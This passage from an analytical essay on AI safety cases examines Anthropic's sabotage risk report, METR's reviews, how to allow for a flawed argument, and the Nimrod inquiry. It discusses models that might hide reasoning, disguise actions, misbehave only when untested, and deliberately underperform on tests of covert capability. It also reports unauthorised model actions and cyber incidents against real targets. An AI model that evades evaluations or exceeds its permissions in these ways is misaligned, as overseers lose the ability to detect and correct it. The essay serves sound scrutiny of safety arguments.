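| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known | High, because Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
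| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, as a joint rating with harm (Claim 4) | See previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

The formula is true by definition, so any error must be in the estimates of its terms. Giving those estimates in words is honest when there is little data, but there is no rule for multiplying "low" by "somewhat low". If one reader takes "low" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 10%, the product of two low terms is one in 10,000 for the first and one in 100 for the second.

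Two further claims deal with what the three kinds leave out. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the threat well enough, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. thezvi points out that the overall rating can't be below "low", whatever the other claims show, because Claim 8 already rates one part of the risk as "low" and a sum of risks can't be smaller than its largest part.

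thezvi also rejects Claim 7. Anthropic has thought hard about how to stop these eight pathways, so its success against them is poor evidence about a ninth that nobody foresaw. In the same way, a model's score on questions from its training data is poor evidence of how it will do on new ones.

The scope of the argument has also narrowed since February. Anthropic's earlier risk report counted harm that a model causes inadvertently, for example through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. The August version leaves out innocent mistakes. thezvi considers this a serious omission, because much of the harm in OpenAI's July incident was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

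### The claim that supports the others

Much of the table depends on Claim 1, which is not listed there. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. The evidence comes mostly from tests, in which models did badly at doing complex reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and misbehaving selectively.

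Several other claims treat an absence of warning signs as evidence of safety. For Claim 2, Anthropic notes that the misbehaviour it has seen looks like overeager work on a task, with no sign of anything hidden behind it. For Claim 3, it relies on having found no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models or in its tests of the current ones. Part of Claim 5 is that a model would need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and that staff would notice at least one and respond. These inferences are much weaker if a model can hide the signs. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, and the first limitation it lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

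The supporting arguments could therefore fail for the same reason, as layers of defence can. Invented numbers for pervasive misalignment illustrate how much this matters.

| | Likelihood | Share of harm not prevented | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claim 1 is true | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |
| Claim 1 is false | 10% | 90% | 9% |

With 90% confidence in Claim 1, the combined figure is

0.9 × 0.3% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.17%

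This is about four times the figure for a reader who takes Claim 1 for granted, and 77% of it comes from the 10% doubt about that claim. Averaging each column first and then multiplying would give 1.9% × 36%, or about 0.7%, which is too low because misalignment is more likely in the same circumstances in which safeguards fail to prevent the harm. In this example, if pervasive misalignment has gone unnoticed, the share of harm not prevented averages 62%, compared with 36% overall.

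thezvi makes the same objection to Claim 6 without numbers. Pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about has, by definition, escaped detection, so Anthropic is unlikely to have prevented the harm it causes. Anthropic says only that prevention is "somewhat likely".

The evidence for Claim 1 is also partly circular, because a model with strong covert capabilities might recognise a test of them and do badly on purpose. thezvi still thinks the claim is probably true for now, but expects it to become less true as models improve.

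Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, has weaker support than Claim 3, and Anthropic is less confident in it. Misalignment limited to a narrow context can still be dangerous. As thezvi observes, the context could be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or has a great deal to gain.

### Why the rating rose

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", because it had little reason to expect dangerous goals from its experience with earlier models and it found none in its alignment tests. The rating also relied on its view that Claude Opus 4.6 could not undermine those tests and had limited ability to reason covertly or carry out long tasks.

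In August the rating rose to "low". Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents in which models had acted against real targets. Anthropic still thought its claims supported a "very low" rating for the pathways they covered, but it was less sure of the claims. For example, the Hugging Face intrusion had made it less confident that ordinary training would not accidentally produce pervasive misbehaviour. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions at the AI Security Institute when it published the assessment.

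The higher rating is therefore a safety margin on the argument itself. The August definition of the threat is narrower than February's, so the rise would probably have been at least as large under the old definition.

### What METR concluded

In October 2026 Jurkovic and colleagues at METR said their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

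That last doubt is serious, because a reassuring result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model's risk is high, and Anthropic's methods return "low" for 95% of low-risk models. If they also return "low" for 10% of high-risk models, a "low" result reduces the observer's estimate to about 1%. If they return "low" for 80% of high-risk models, the estimate falls only to about 9%.

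METR's own reason for agreeing was that a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, but this holds only until a stronger model replaces it. METR has also found it hard to tell how close models are to being that capable. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it made poor choices about what to measure. METR judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it wanted more time and information to make a confident assessment.

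How close Model 2 seems to the limit depends on the measure. It is only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

METR's doubts about the alignment evidence developed over several reviews. Anthropic's first sabotage risk report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 in March, its main disagreement was about how reliably the alignment assessment would reveal a misaligned model. By October this weakness was one of the main reasons not to rely on Anthropic's argument.

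A reviewer can reject an argument without rejecting its conclusion, as happened with another part of Anthropic's reports, on the risks of AI automating research. In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low". In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion, then wrote an updated review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, since an early warning is useful only if it comes while the risk is still low. Together they suggest that the margin was smaller than Anthropic believed.

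Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. For the November work, METR saw extensive private data, but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe which kinds of evidence were missing.

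Redacting the evidence may be a fair compromise, but it removes much of what makes a safety case better than a rating alone. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement about it.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

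The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out how to allow for a mistaken argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which used the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as its main example. A calculated risk is correct only if the theory, the model and the arithmetic behind it are all sound. The full risk is

P(harm) = P(harm if sound) × P(sound) + P(harm if flawed) × P(flawed)

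Suppose a safety argument puts the risk at one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk would be one in a thousand if it were. Then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or eleven in a million. About ten of the eleven come from the chance of a flaw. If the developer improved its safeguards until the calculated risk was zero, the full risk would fall only from eleven in a million to ten. Halving the chance of a flaw would reduce it to six.

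A second argument can help in the same way as a second layer of defence. If either of two arguments would be enough on its own, and each has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the full risk is about 1.1 in a million. If the two arguments share half of their possible flaws, the risk rises to about six in a million. For Anthropic's argument, a false Claim 1 would be a shared flaw.

Nobody can measure the chance of a flaw or the risk that would remain if there were one, so the formula doesn't give a reliable total. It does show when a very small estimate isn't believable. To defend an overall risk near one in a million, the developer in this example would have to be at least 99.9% sure of its reasoning, which seems hard to justify for a long argument about models a few months old.

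### Stating confidence in a safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Stephen Barrett and colleagues looked for ways to express such doubts. They used the Assurance 2.0 method, in which a safety case includes a record of "defeaters", or reasons its argument might fail. They tested the method on an argument that a model cannot help with cyberattacks.

They found it hard to put a number on confidence, although trying to do so could improve the safety case. Part of the difficulty is that an expert has to know how the claims in an argument are related as well as how likely each one is. Suppose an argument needs ten claims, and the expert is 95% confident in each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all ten claims are true is about 60%. If the doubts all come from one shared assumption, the chance could be as high as 95%, and if no two claims could be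 false together, it is only 50%.

Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts on the claims at the bottom of the argument, much as Lorenz and Fritz later did. Others can repeat this and inspect the models' reasoning, but copies of one model may agree because they share a mistake.

Barrett and colleagues also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. In the invented example above, halving the doubt about Claim 1 from 10% to 5% reduces the combined figure by 37%, while halving the share of harm not prevented when Claim 1 is true reduces it by only 12%. A developer with those numbers should therefore test for covert capabilities first.

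### The Nimrod and the search for reassurance

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in the *Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

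The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a way to document its safety. BAE Systems left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave argued that safety cases in general tend to be self-fulfilling, because their writers set out to show that a system is safe when they should be asking what could make it dangerous. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes.

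QinetiQ, the outside adviser that was supposed to check the work independently, did not correct the problem and supported the safety case without reading BAE Systems' reports properly. METR has been far more critical of Anthropic than QinetiQ was of BAE Systems, and its example suggests that independent reviewers help most when they publish their disagreements.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short, proportionate, easy to understand and available to the people who run the system, and written by those people instead of consultants. Anthropic's staff write their own reports, but a 186-page report isn't short, and thezvi, who supports publishing them, found the August one hard to get through. In OpenAI's dissent report, somebody has the job of arguing that the training team is wrong, which deals more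 directly with confirmation bias.
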